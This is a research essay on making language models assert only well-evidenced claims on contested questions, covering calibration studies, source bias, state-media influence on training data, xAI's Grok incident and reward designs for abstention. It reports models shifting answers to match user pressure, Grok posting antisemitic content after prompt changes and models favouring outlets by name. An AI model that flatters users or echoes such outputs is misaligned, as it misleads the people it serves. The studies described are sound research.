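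Such a correction can even make calibration worse when annotators disagree. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built a small artificial dataset in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of items. Fitting the correction to the majority answers lowered the usual calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error measured against the annotators' actual spread of answers from 6.26% to 9.64%.

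Both papers recommend matching the spread of opinion instead of the majority. That suits questions of interpretation, where only people's judgements settle the answer, but it suits disputed facts less well, because the share of epidemiologists who believe that the Ostrey stove ban worked is not the probability that it did.

Disagreement among annotators also makes poor calibration hard to interpret. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested three small commercial models on grading decisions in education. When the human annotators were unanimous, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5 points for Claude Haiku, 7 for Gemini Lite and 9 for GPT Nano. When the annotators split two to one, the gaps rose to 21, 37 and 18 points. The models may be worse at hard cases, or the majority's decision may be unreliable in those cases. The paper concludes that the models'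 uncertainty was at least partly appropriate.

Sometimes an experiment can supply the missing answer. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) turned published biological data into 96,000 hypotheses, for example that a certain drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain line of cancer cells. For each hypothesis, they showed models up to 16 related results but not the experiment that had tested it directly. They then asked the models for the probability that this experiment supported the hypothesis.

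GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses reasonably well, with discrimination scores of 0.74 and 0.75. But the average squared error of their probabilities was not significantly lower than it would have been if they had always answered 50%. Their probabilities were mostly too low, so an 80% threshold would have withheld many hypotheses that should have passed. The test's design may partly explain the low probabilities. Igoe and colleagues made half of the hypotheses true, although their source data were far less balanced, so a low starting estimate could have been sensible. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse.

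Biologists are not sharply divided over most of these hypotheses, so the test covers open claims better than contested ones. It also works only for claims that someone has tested directly, and no one has run such an experiment on Ostrey.

A third substitute for an answer key is an expert panel's rating of the evidence. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models on 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, whose authors rate their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. The models had to pick the rating for each claim. The ratings reflect both the strength of the evidence and how far the sources agree, so they are close to what applying an evidentiary threshold requires.

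When given only the claim, Mistral-7B matched the experts on 52.9% of claims, slightly below the 53.9% it would have matched by always answering "high". Its score fell to 4.3% when the user added that leading climate scientists favoured a different rating at the far end of the scale. With a summary of the evidence in the prompt, the score recovered to 38.1%. It reached 58.6% only when the prompt also included the experts' explanation of their rating, which often nearly reveals the answer.

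Describing research gaps as well as evidence made some models, especially in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, more likely to change their answers to match the user's view. This is a serious problem for contested claims, because an honest summary of the evidence will nearly always mention gaps and users will often push for one side. A threshold is unreliable if a single sentence from the user can overturn the confidence score it is applied to. The models were all small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less susceptible.

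### Ratings of news outlets

Many disputes depend on which sources deserve trust, and news outlets are a convenient test because companies rate them professionally. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) showed three models the homepages of 2,302 English-language outlets, asked whether each outlet was reliable, and compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard. NewsGuard's staff assess outlets on criteria such as accuracy, corrections and transparency.

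The models classified 85 to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable as unreliable. They were less accurate on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini classified 33% of those as unreliable. The models' classifications matched Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings more than 90% of the time on the clearest cases, but varied on outlets of medium credibility. GPT-4o mini classified 75% of these as unreliable and Llama 3.1 classified 66% as unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them about evenly between reliable and unreliable.

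Among outlets that NewsGuard rates as reliable, all three models also called right-leaning ones unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Even an unbiased judge might show some of this asymmetry. If unreliable outlets are more common on one side in the ratings, and a homepage gives only weak evidence, a judge who relies on that pattern will misjudge more of that side's reliable outlets. Whatever the cause, accurate reports from those outlets will count for less than they should when a model applies a threshold.

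An outlet's name alone can have a large effect on whether a model judges a source credible. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed an image-reading model the same news articles under eight mastheads and asked whether the source was credible. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no." Converted to percentages, the chance of "yes" ranged from about 1% for the *National Enquirer* to 99.8% for *The New York Times*.

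The model's ranking largely matched that of Media Bias/Fact Check, with a correlation of 0.88, but with only eight outlets the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. The model mistakenly gave the *Daily Mail* about an 81% chance of "yes", just enough to pass an 80% threshold, and ranked it above the *Daily Mirror*, which the professional raters placed higher. These percentages depend on how the researchers worded the question, so the ranking is more informative than the exact values.

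In another test, the publication's name influenced the model's judgement about 1.8 times as much as whether the article was well sourced. A familiar name is a reasonable starting point for judging an unread article, but it should matter less once the reader can see the evidence.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of preference on real news. The study used 3,855 events from AllSides, which collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same story, and had models choose one of the three articles. Showing the outlets' names, or swapping them between articles, changed the choices considerably. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and chose a right-leaning outlet's article more often when it carried a left-leaning outlet's name.

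Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preference for some sources, and sometimes increased it. The researchers also checked whether the models favour outlets whose names often occur near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Those counts did not explain how the models ranked the outlets. Fox News, for example, had high counts but a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but high rankings.

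These studies alone cannot show that a model is wrong to trust one outlet more than another. The professional ratings are the closest thing to a standard for judging this, but they are disputed too. Republican politicians in the United States have accused NewsGuard of bias against conservative outlets. A developer who calibrated a model to NewsGuard would please people who accept its criteria but confirm the suspicions of others.

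### The speaker's identity

A label can also change a model's verdict on a statement even when the label gives no information about reliability. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics and then rate how much they agreed with each one. When no author was named, average agreement was generally above 90%. The models had written the statements themselves and probably avoided extreme positions, which makes the high agreement less impressive.

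Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 percentage points. On international relations, its agreement fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that someone from China should be expected to support the One-China principle. An author's nationality doesn't affect whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. If anything, a statement that goes against its author's expected loyalties usually deserves a little more attention.

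Party names can have a similar effect. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) asked several models political questions that contained false or unproven assumptions. ChatGPT rejected statements about the AfD, a German far-right party, disproportionately often, even when it lacked the knowledge to judge them. The study leaves open whether ChatGPT was opposing the party or imitating how people challenge controversial subjects. Either way, the rejections did not come from assessing the evidence. A model that applied an evidentiary threshold would need to treat an unfamiliar claim about the AfD like one about any other party.

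### Different languages, different facts

The supply of text on a political subject depends partly on who is allowed to publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this effect from training data to models' answers. They searched a large public collection of Chinese web text for passages that closely matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. About 1.6% of all documents matched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, up to 24% matched.

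Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so removing official sites from the training data would miss most of them. A model trained on this text would also have little indication that so many pages had a common origin.

To test the effect directly, the researchers continued training an open model, Llama 2 13B, on different kinds of Chinese text. When asked in Chinese about the Chinese government, the model trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese news about the same topics, or on ordinary Chinese web text, had weaker effects in the same direction.

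Commercial models behaved as this experiment would predict. In a blind comparison reported by Waight and colleagues, nine people compared answers to the same questions about China's leaders or institutions, asked in Chinese and in English. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, answers in the local language favoured the government more where the press was less free, and the language made little difference where the press was free. The political science site Good Authority reports the same pattern in a repetition with GPT-5.5.

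The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations. An answer favourable to a government may also be true. But together the studies make a good case that a government can change what a model treats as established without controlling the company that builds it.

Languages with little text online may be especially exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. The paper also compares Russian and Ukrainian state media, which take opposing positions on Crimea. Russia's English-language outlets cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine, so a model searching for English text on a third country will more often find the Russian account.

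Text missing from the training data matters as much as planted text. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, filtered Russian-language data on certain topics for this reason. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that when a law punishes one side of a debate, the remaining text appears unanimous even though the public may not be. A model trained on that text can't take into account arguments that people were afraid to publish. The drawback of filtering is that the developers had to decide which topics and sites were suspect, relying partly on a list from Latvia's media regulator. Someone who disputed that list would say they had replaced one government's judgement with another's.

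Related effects appear on questions of opinion. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues and found that the models often took opposite sides. On disputes between countries that speak different languages, models tended to support the country whose language the question was asked in. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 48 Swiss referenda to nine models in four languages. GPT-5.4 voted the same way across languages 98% of the time, but a model from the French company Mistral did so only 50% of the time.

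Language sometimes matters less. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found few differences in the political opinions that models expressed across five Western languages, but many differences between models. The similarity across languages fits the finding that language makes little difference where the press is free. The differences between models mean that an English-speaking user could get a different answer by switching models, even with the same instruction to assert only what is well substantiated.

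### Grok in July 2025

The best-known attempt to apply such an instruction to contested claims, made with Grok, ended badly. Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, and its owner, Elon Musk, had complained that it repeated the views of established media. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Czopek reports that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

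Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added two relevant lines to Grok's system prompt. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The other was the line about politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, a version from two months earlier had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media. Users soon noticed a shift to the right. In one answer, Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

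On 8 July, Grok published a series of antisemitic posts. It linked Jewish surnames to extremist activism, praised Hitler as the person best suited to deal with the supposed problem, and called itself "MechaHitler". The posts began with replies about an account that had insulted children killed in a flood in Texas, and some of the worst were replies to leading questions from users. That evening xAI said it was deleting the posts. It also took the bot offline for a time and removed the line about politically incorrect claims.

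The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, xAI gave a fuller account, blaming a separate change to the code that feeds the bot, not the underlying model. The company said old code had exposed Grok to the influence of users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that the outdated instructions led the bot to mirror the tone and context of posts on X and told it not to fear politically incorrect statements.

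The revised prompt restored the evidentiary threshold in a stricter form. Politically incorrect claims now had to be "well substantiated with empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". For controversial questions, the prompt told Grok to search for sources representing all parties and to assume that viewpoints from both the media and X users were biased. The new wording is more specific about what kind of evidence counts, but it still doesn't define how much is enough.

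The episode is not a clean test of whether models can follow this sort of instruction. xAI changed more than one line at about the same time and, by its own account, also changed the code that determined what text Grok saw. Even without the code change, it would be hard to tell whether Grok misjudged how well a claim was supported or failed to apply the threshold, because the line about media bias affects how Grok weighs its sources, while the line about substantiation sets the standard.

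The posts that became famous were the most shocking ones. No one published a full count of the politically incorrect claims that Grok asserted and withheld that week, so its coverage and accuracy are unknown. Praise for Hitler was not a borderline claim that a slightly higher threshold would have stopped. Grok had behaved strangely under other prompts too. In May, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt.

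A proper test would ask the same model the same questions many times, adding one line to the prompt at a time, and have people judge the evidence for each claim without knowing which prompt produced it. The episode does show that the phrase "well substantiated" was not enough to prevent these posts when other text in the prompt worked against it.

### What written standards count as adequate evidence

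Other developers and the US government have also written down what they expect of models on disputed questions. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should take an objective point of view by default. When a topic has several sides, the model should describe the significant views, particularly those that reliable sources support, and give each attention in proportion to its support. The document does not define a reliable source, so a model has to judge reliability itself, with whatever skew it has learned.

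Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should think and act, puts more weight on the model's own assessment. Claude should hold beliefs with a confidence that fits the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. It should say plainly what the evidence clearly shows, and offer balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. This lets Claude depart from an official body that is wrong, but it also permits a model with skewed confidence to contradict one that is right.

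The US standard comes from a July 2025 executive order on the models that federal agencies buy. The order requires these models to be "truth-seeking", which means they must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A second principle, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to manipulate answers in favour of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

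The order's supporters can point to real failures, such as the historically inaccurate images of people that Gemini generated, which led Google to suspend the feature in 2024 after users publicised them. But the order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism, both subjects of empirical research, among the concepts it objects to. In effect, it settles part of a contested question before anyone looks at the evidence. A model that applied the truth-seeking principle to a question about discrimination in hiring would have to weigh the studies, but a cautious developer might read the second principle as a reason to have the model avoid the subject.

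None of the three documents sets a numerical threshold or explains how to tell independent reports from copies. They would probably produce similar hedged answers on a case like Ostrey. They differ more when an official body firmly takes one side. OpenAI's wording would usually favour that body as a reliable source, Anthropic's explicitly allows the model to disagree with it, and the order's truth-seeking principle gives official bodies no special standing.

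### Deferring to expert consensus

A simpler rule would be to assert whatever most experts in the field accept. The main argument for it is that specialists have usually seen more of the evidence than is available to a model, and can criticise it in ways that a reader of their summaries can't. The rule also protects against repetition, since copying a press release many times doesn't change how many experts accept its claims. And it gives developers something they can check, because finding out what most climate scientists think is much easier than finding out independently whether they are right.

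A small calculation shows how strong this case can be. Suppose that a consensus is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions in some field, that a model judging the evidence for itself is right about 70%, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the consensus is right is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27/0.34 ≈ 79%

A model that followed its own judgement over the expert consensus in these cases would be wrong about four times in five. But the consensus view would also fall just short of an 80% threshold, so the model should report it as the experts' view without asserting it. When the model and the experts agree, the chance that they are right is about 95%. In practice, the model has probably learned from the experts' own writing, so its agreement adds less than this figure suggests.

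Critics of deference can point to cases where official experts were confidently wrong. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact that Covid-19 was not airborne. In July, 239 scientists urged health bodies to recognise airborne transmission, and the WHO later did so. A model that deferred to the WHO throughout that spring would have asserted a false claim about a matter of life and death. It is much less clear that a model judging the evidence for itself would have done better, since most of the text available at the time supported the WHO's position.

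Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence if they share sources or funders or, as in the Russian case, face punishment for dissent. In the most bitter disputes, the parties disagree about who the experts are. Economists, epidemiologists and teachers could each claim to be the experts on whether schools should have closed during the pandemic, and part of that question is about values, on which none of them has more expertise than anyone else.

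A reasonable compromise is to give consensus a lot of weight where specialists have examined the question, can disagree safely and have reached their conclusions from separate lines of evidence. Elsewhere the model can still accurately report what experts believe, because "Most specialists think that X" can pass a threshold that "X" fails. The claim about specialists needs its own evidence, such as a survey or a formal assessment, because a model's impression of expert opinion comes from the same text as its other beliefs. No such evidence exists for Ostrey. One health office and one trade association have taken positions, and a model that reported this as "experts agree" or "experts are divided" would be inventing a consensus or a debate.

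## Training models to follow a threshold, and checking them from outside

When Moon trained a model on worked examples of obeying a threshold, the model mostly learned to react to particular wordings. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Developers already use this method on questions with known answers, usually giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that scoring, a guess can score higher than abstaining but never lower, so training doesn't favor abstaining.

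### A reward that depends on the threshold

Let p be the threshold stated in the prompt and q the model's chance of answering a question correctly. The model earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer. Its average reward for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × p/(1 − p) = (q − p)/(1 − p)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering has a higher expected score only when q is above p. This is the earlier penalty rule, except that the threshold now sets the penalty.

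Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this reward on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. (They are a different group from the Wu and colleagues who tested chained prompts.) For each maths problem, they drew a random threshold between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt, using the wording Kalai and colleagues proposed. They called this method explicit risk thresholding.

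The training failed to make the model follow the threshold. The model abstained about equally often whatever threshold it was given, and it declined too many questions even at a threshold of 0, where abstaining never improves the score. Wu and colleagues blamed the noise of training on so many thresholds at once.

### How training lost the threshold

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in GRPO, the widely used training algorithm behind that experiment. For each question, the model writes a group of replies, eight in their own runs. GRPO then gives each reply an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that reply more or less probable:

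advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that six of the eight replies abstain and two are wrong.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Reward for abstaining | 0 | 0 |
| Group's average reward | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Advantage of abstaining | 0.58 | 0.58 |

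The penalty for a wrong answer is nine times as large at the stricter threshold, but so is the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference, so training discourages the wrong answers equally at both thresholds. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards. If a share s of the replies earn the higher reward, the two advantages are √((1 − s)/s) and −√(s/(1 − s)), neither of which depends on p.

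The model learns nothing from a group whose replies all earn the same reward. The value of p has an effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training, and doubling the group size to 16 replies did not solve the problem.

He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, a wrong answer's advantage becomes −0.75 at p = 0.5 and −6.75 at p = 0.9. But large penalties can now dominate training, since a wrong answer at p = 0.99 would cost 99 points. To limit this, they multiplied all three rewards by (1 − p)^b, which makes the average reward for answering

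(1 − p)^(b − 1) × (q − p)

This still changes from negative to positive exactly where q equals p, whatever the value of b. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish thresholds early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 1, it hardly learned to distinguish them. The researchers chose to raise b gradually from 0 to 1 during training.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 30,000 maths and factual questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The behaviour of models trained by three earlier methods, including explicit risk thresholding, barely changed. On competition maths, the new model responded fairly smoothly to thresholds 0.01 apart, and continued to respond up to 0.95, although the thresholds used in training went no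 higher than 0.90.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to respond to a stated threshold, but 81% is nine points short of 90%. A 30-billion-parameter version met its targets almost exactly when the researchers pooled all the questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, it missed its targets by an average of 37 points, about the same as a model with ordinary training. It abstained more than that model and so lost fewer points, but the answers it gave were about as unreliable. The training changed when the model answered, but did not give it a sound estimate of how likely it was to be right about obscure facts.

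The reported figures are also totals, so they do not show whether the model ever declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one. The researchers tested the model with the same prompt wording they had used in training. Moon's trained models lost nearly all their caution when the prompt asked for a short reply, so a fair test of the new method would vary the wording.

### One model or several

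An earlier approach, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, proposed it after testing 11 existing models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, without extra training. In their prompts, a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points.

On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although the models got 6% to 36% of the questions wrong. They almost never abstained on school maths. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a problem was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number.

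Mohamadi and colleagues go too far in concluding that prompts can't make up for missing training. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of graduate-level science questions with no stated penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100. The newer models in the open-rubric experiment also responded to stated thresholds.

The researchers then trained small models with fixed penalties. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on hard maths problems and a 1.7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Each row shows a separately trained version.

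| Penalty | Implied threshold | Maths: coverage | Maths: accuracy when answering | Medicine: coverage | Medicine: accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.9% | 88.6% | 100% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 7.3% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 65.6% | 95.8% | 0.4% | too few answers |

Every version that answered a meaningful number of questions was more accurate than its threshold required. The abstentions were also well targeted. The penalty-0 version was right only 34% of the time on the maths problems that the penalty-1 version usually declined, compared with 88% overall. The model had little medical knowledge, so under the strict threshold set by a penalty of 10, it answered almost none of the medical questions.

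Mohamadi and colleagues argued that a model with limited capacity can't suit every penalty and has to specialise in one. In their logic-puzzle experiment, versions trained with different penalties each did best under different scoring rules, usually close to the ones they were trained with. On maths, this was true of only three of the five versions. A perfect match would still show only that different penalties call for different behaviour, which a single model could also produce if it used the penalty in its prompt.

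They did train one such model on maths, drawing its penalty from the five in the table and stating it in the prompt. The stated penalty had some effect, but much less than training separate versions did. The model behaved largely as if the penalty for every wrong answer were 3.6 points, the average of the five.

He and colleagues' later success shows that a single adjustable model can have enough capacity, at least at 4 billion parameters. But their diagnosis does not fully explain the earlier failure, because Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Shorter training may be part of the reason. The earlier run lasted 150 steps and the later one nearly 600, and in the later run, results at the strictest threshold separated from the others only around halfway through. Separate models may still do better at their own penalties, since He and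 colleagues did not compare their model with them.

Either kind of training can fail if users regenerate a reply until the model stops abstaining, because this in effect lowers the threshold. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked their penalty-1 puzzle model each question up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer, the share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but wrong answers also rose, to just under 8%.

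### Confidence scores with an external cutoff

A developer can instead ask the model only for a confidence score and let software compare it with the threshold, as Moon did and as Wang and colleagues did when rescoring their results. Training can improve the score. Wu and colleagues averaged the threshold reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives a reward for a stated confidence c:

2c − c² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong

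If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states confidence c, the average reward is 2qc − c². This is highest when c equals q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. When q is 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.27 for stating 90%.

After training on maths, the model's discrimination score rose from 0.72 to 0.90 on very hard maths problems and from 0.56 to 0.70 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had never trained on. But on SimpleQA the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was still about 46 points. Wu and colleagues call calibration a skill that transfers to new subjects. Their results suggest that the ability to rank answers transferred much better than the level of confidence, which an external cutoff depends on.

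Stated confidence can also be too coarse for a precise cutoff. A similarly trained model studied by He and colleagues reported confidence only in steps of 0.1. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model, cutoffs of 67% and 83% produced practically the same results. With a 91% cutoff, the model answered only 43% of the maths problems correctly, compared with 63% for the version trained directly on the penalty corresponding to that cutoff.

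The usual fix for a poor confidence score is to rescale it using questions with known answers. Those questions must resemble the ones users will ask and be in the same language. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 is calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model designed for many languages, is overconfident in all of them. If the score is rescaled using English questions, an 80% cutoff could therefore correspond to a quite different accuracy in another language.

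### Calibration within subgroups

Even within one language and one topic, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions. Among answers with an estimated reliability of 70 to 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the remaining answers. Software with a 70% cutoff would release both groups.

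Their remedy, multicalibration, requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. The software finds the group and confidence level with the worst mismatch, judged by its size and the number of answers it affects. It then sets the confidence for those answers to their observed accuracy, and repeats this until the remaining errors are small enough. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. This reduced the average squared error of the confidence estimates by 4.5 to 15.0% on four sets of questions, compared with grouping by topic alone.

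The same method would fix the problem in the previous section's invented example of 1,400 claims by swapping the model's confidence in the two contested groups.

However, someone would have to decide which claims are contested and which side the training text favours. They would also need to know, for many of those claims, whether each one is true. If 60% of the claims in a group are true, a sample of 50 estimates that share to within about 14 percentage points and a sample of 400 to within about 5, but few disputes include 400 claims that have since been settled.

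### Retrieval that records origins

None of these corrections would reveal that forty Ostrey articles repeat one press release. Retrieval software could record who published each page, when, and which study or statement its figures came from. It could then group pages with a common origin and show the model one report with forty copies. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues give some reason for optimism. Most of the models they tested distinguished copies from independent reports when the prompt stated the origin of each, and a written rule about weighing evidence helped further.

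Finding the origin is the difficult part. A link to the press release or a long passage of identical wording makes the origin easy to identify, but a journalist who rewrites the release and cites only "officials" leaves far fewer clues. A record of publishers alone would often fail to identify the origin, because copies spread well beyond the original site, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state-scripted articles.

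Grouping can also go too far. If two papers analyse the same hospital records using different methods, each provides a partly independent check on the other's analysis. Together they provide more support than one report but less than two fully independent ones. Even a perfect record of origins would not show whether the health office counted the admissions correctly.

### Staged questioning

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) presents chain-of-self-questioning (CoSQ), a method that needs no training and no access to the model's probabilities. The model lists the information required to answer a question, then rates its support for each item from 0 to 1. In the main version, it answers only if the average rating reaches a cutoff, and when answering, it sees only the items that passed. This takes three calls to the model instead of one.

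Şenol tested 11 models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The first row shows the models' results with an ordinary prompt to reason before answering.

| Method | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning prompt | 100% | 86.9% | 13.1% |
| CoSQ, cutoff 0.5 | 94.5% | 88.5% | 10.9% |
| CoSQ, cutoff 0.8 | 93.7% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
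| CoSQ, cutoff 0.9 | 87.6% | 89.7% | 8.9% |

CoSQ reduced wrong answers in all 11 models, but moving the cutoff between 0.5 and 0.8 made little difference because the models' ratings clustered at the top of the scale. At a cutoff of 0.9, about 69% of the abstentions were on questions that the same model had answered correctly with the ordinary prompt. Abstaining at random would give about 87%, so CoSQ does better than chance, but it still withholds roughly two right answers for every wrong one it prevents.

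If a wrong answer lost 9 points, as a 90% threshold implies, CoSQ at 0.9 would score about −0.01 per question, compared with −0.31 for the ordinary prompt. That removes nearly all of the loss but is no better than declining every question. On 300 open-ended questions, accuracy at the same cutoff was only 67%. Şenol therefore treats the cutoff as a setting to tune by experiment and warns that it isn't a probability.

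An average can also hide a low rating on a crucial item. Suppose a model rates three items for Ostrey: the date of the ban (0.99), the admission counts (0.95) and the absence of another explanation for the fall (0.5). The average is 0.81, so the claim passes a cutoff of 0.8, although the whole dispute is about the third item. A version that averages only the critical items would reject the claim if the model marked the last two as critical. But the same model still supplies the ratings, and if it had accepted the press release's account, it might rate the third item at 0.9.

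### Whose labels?

Reinforcement learning needs a program that can mark an answer right or wrong. Rescaling and multicalibration need labelled examples, and CoSQ needs them to choose a sensible cutoff. Developers need labels that neither side of a dispute controls, because if one party supplies them, q in the formulas above becomes the chance that this party would approve the answer. Suppose 60% of a group of claims are true but the labeller accepts 95% of them. A model trained to a 90% threshold would learn to assert them all, and it would score 95% on any test that used the same labels.

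**Resolved forecasts** come closest for many political and economic disputes, because the outcome is unknown when the model answers. Some researchers already train models this way; He and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Turtel and colleagues on reinforcement learning from prediction outcomes. Both sides must agree beforehand on what counts as the outcome and who measures it. A hundred forecasts that all depend on one election also amount to far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

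A model may also be well calibrated on forecasts but not on claims about past causes, just as training on maths did not produce reliable confidence on SimpleQA. A forecast bears on the Ostrey claim only if it compares the next town to ban wood stoves with similar towns that don't.

**Computation** supplies the cleanest labels, which is why most of these training experiments include maths. Even so, Mohamadi and colleagues found that 10 to 21% of the maths answers their program marked wrong differed from the answer key only in notation. In public disputes, computation can catch impossible or inconsistent figures. The models tested by Pradhan and Goley mostly failed to make such checks without being asked, but a developer could generate thousands of examples and train a model to do so. As with the Ostrey calculation, these checks can't show whether the underlying numbers were reported honestly.

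**Replication results** address scientific claims more directly, since a new team collects new data. The biological test by Igoe and colleagues used similar labels and shows that at least one field can supply them in large numbers. Replication labels are noisier than an answer key. Suppose researchers repeat 200 studies, half of which reported a real effect. If a replication detects a real effect 80% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 5% of the time, 115 replications will fail, 20 of them for real effects, so about one in six "false" labels would be wrong.

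Such labels could support a rough threshold but not a very strict one, unless several teams repeated each study. Researchers also choose which studies to repeat, so the results may not represent the field. Many disputed policies, including the Ostrey ban, happened once in one place, so no one can simply run them again.

**Agreement across opposed raters** uses people who usually disagree. The platform X applies a rule of this kind to decide which user-written notes to show beneath posts. Suppose raters from side A accept claims that favour their side 95% of the time when the claims are true and 80% when they are false, while raters from side B accept those same claims 60% and 10% of the time. Acceptance by one rater from side A then multiplies the odds that such a claim is true by only about 1.19, while acceptance by one from side B multiplies them by 6, a larger increase than if ten independent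 raters from side A all accepted it.

This fails when both sides share a mistake or have read the same faulty report. Raters who know how the system works may also reject true claims to keep them from passing. The choice of sides matters too, since a panel balanced between left and right may not represent the dispute between the health office and the stove-makers.

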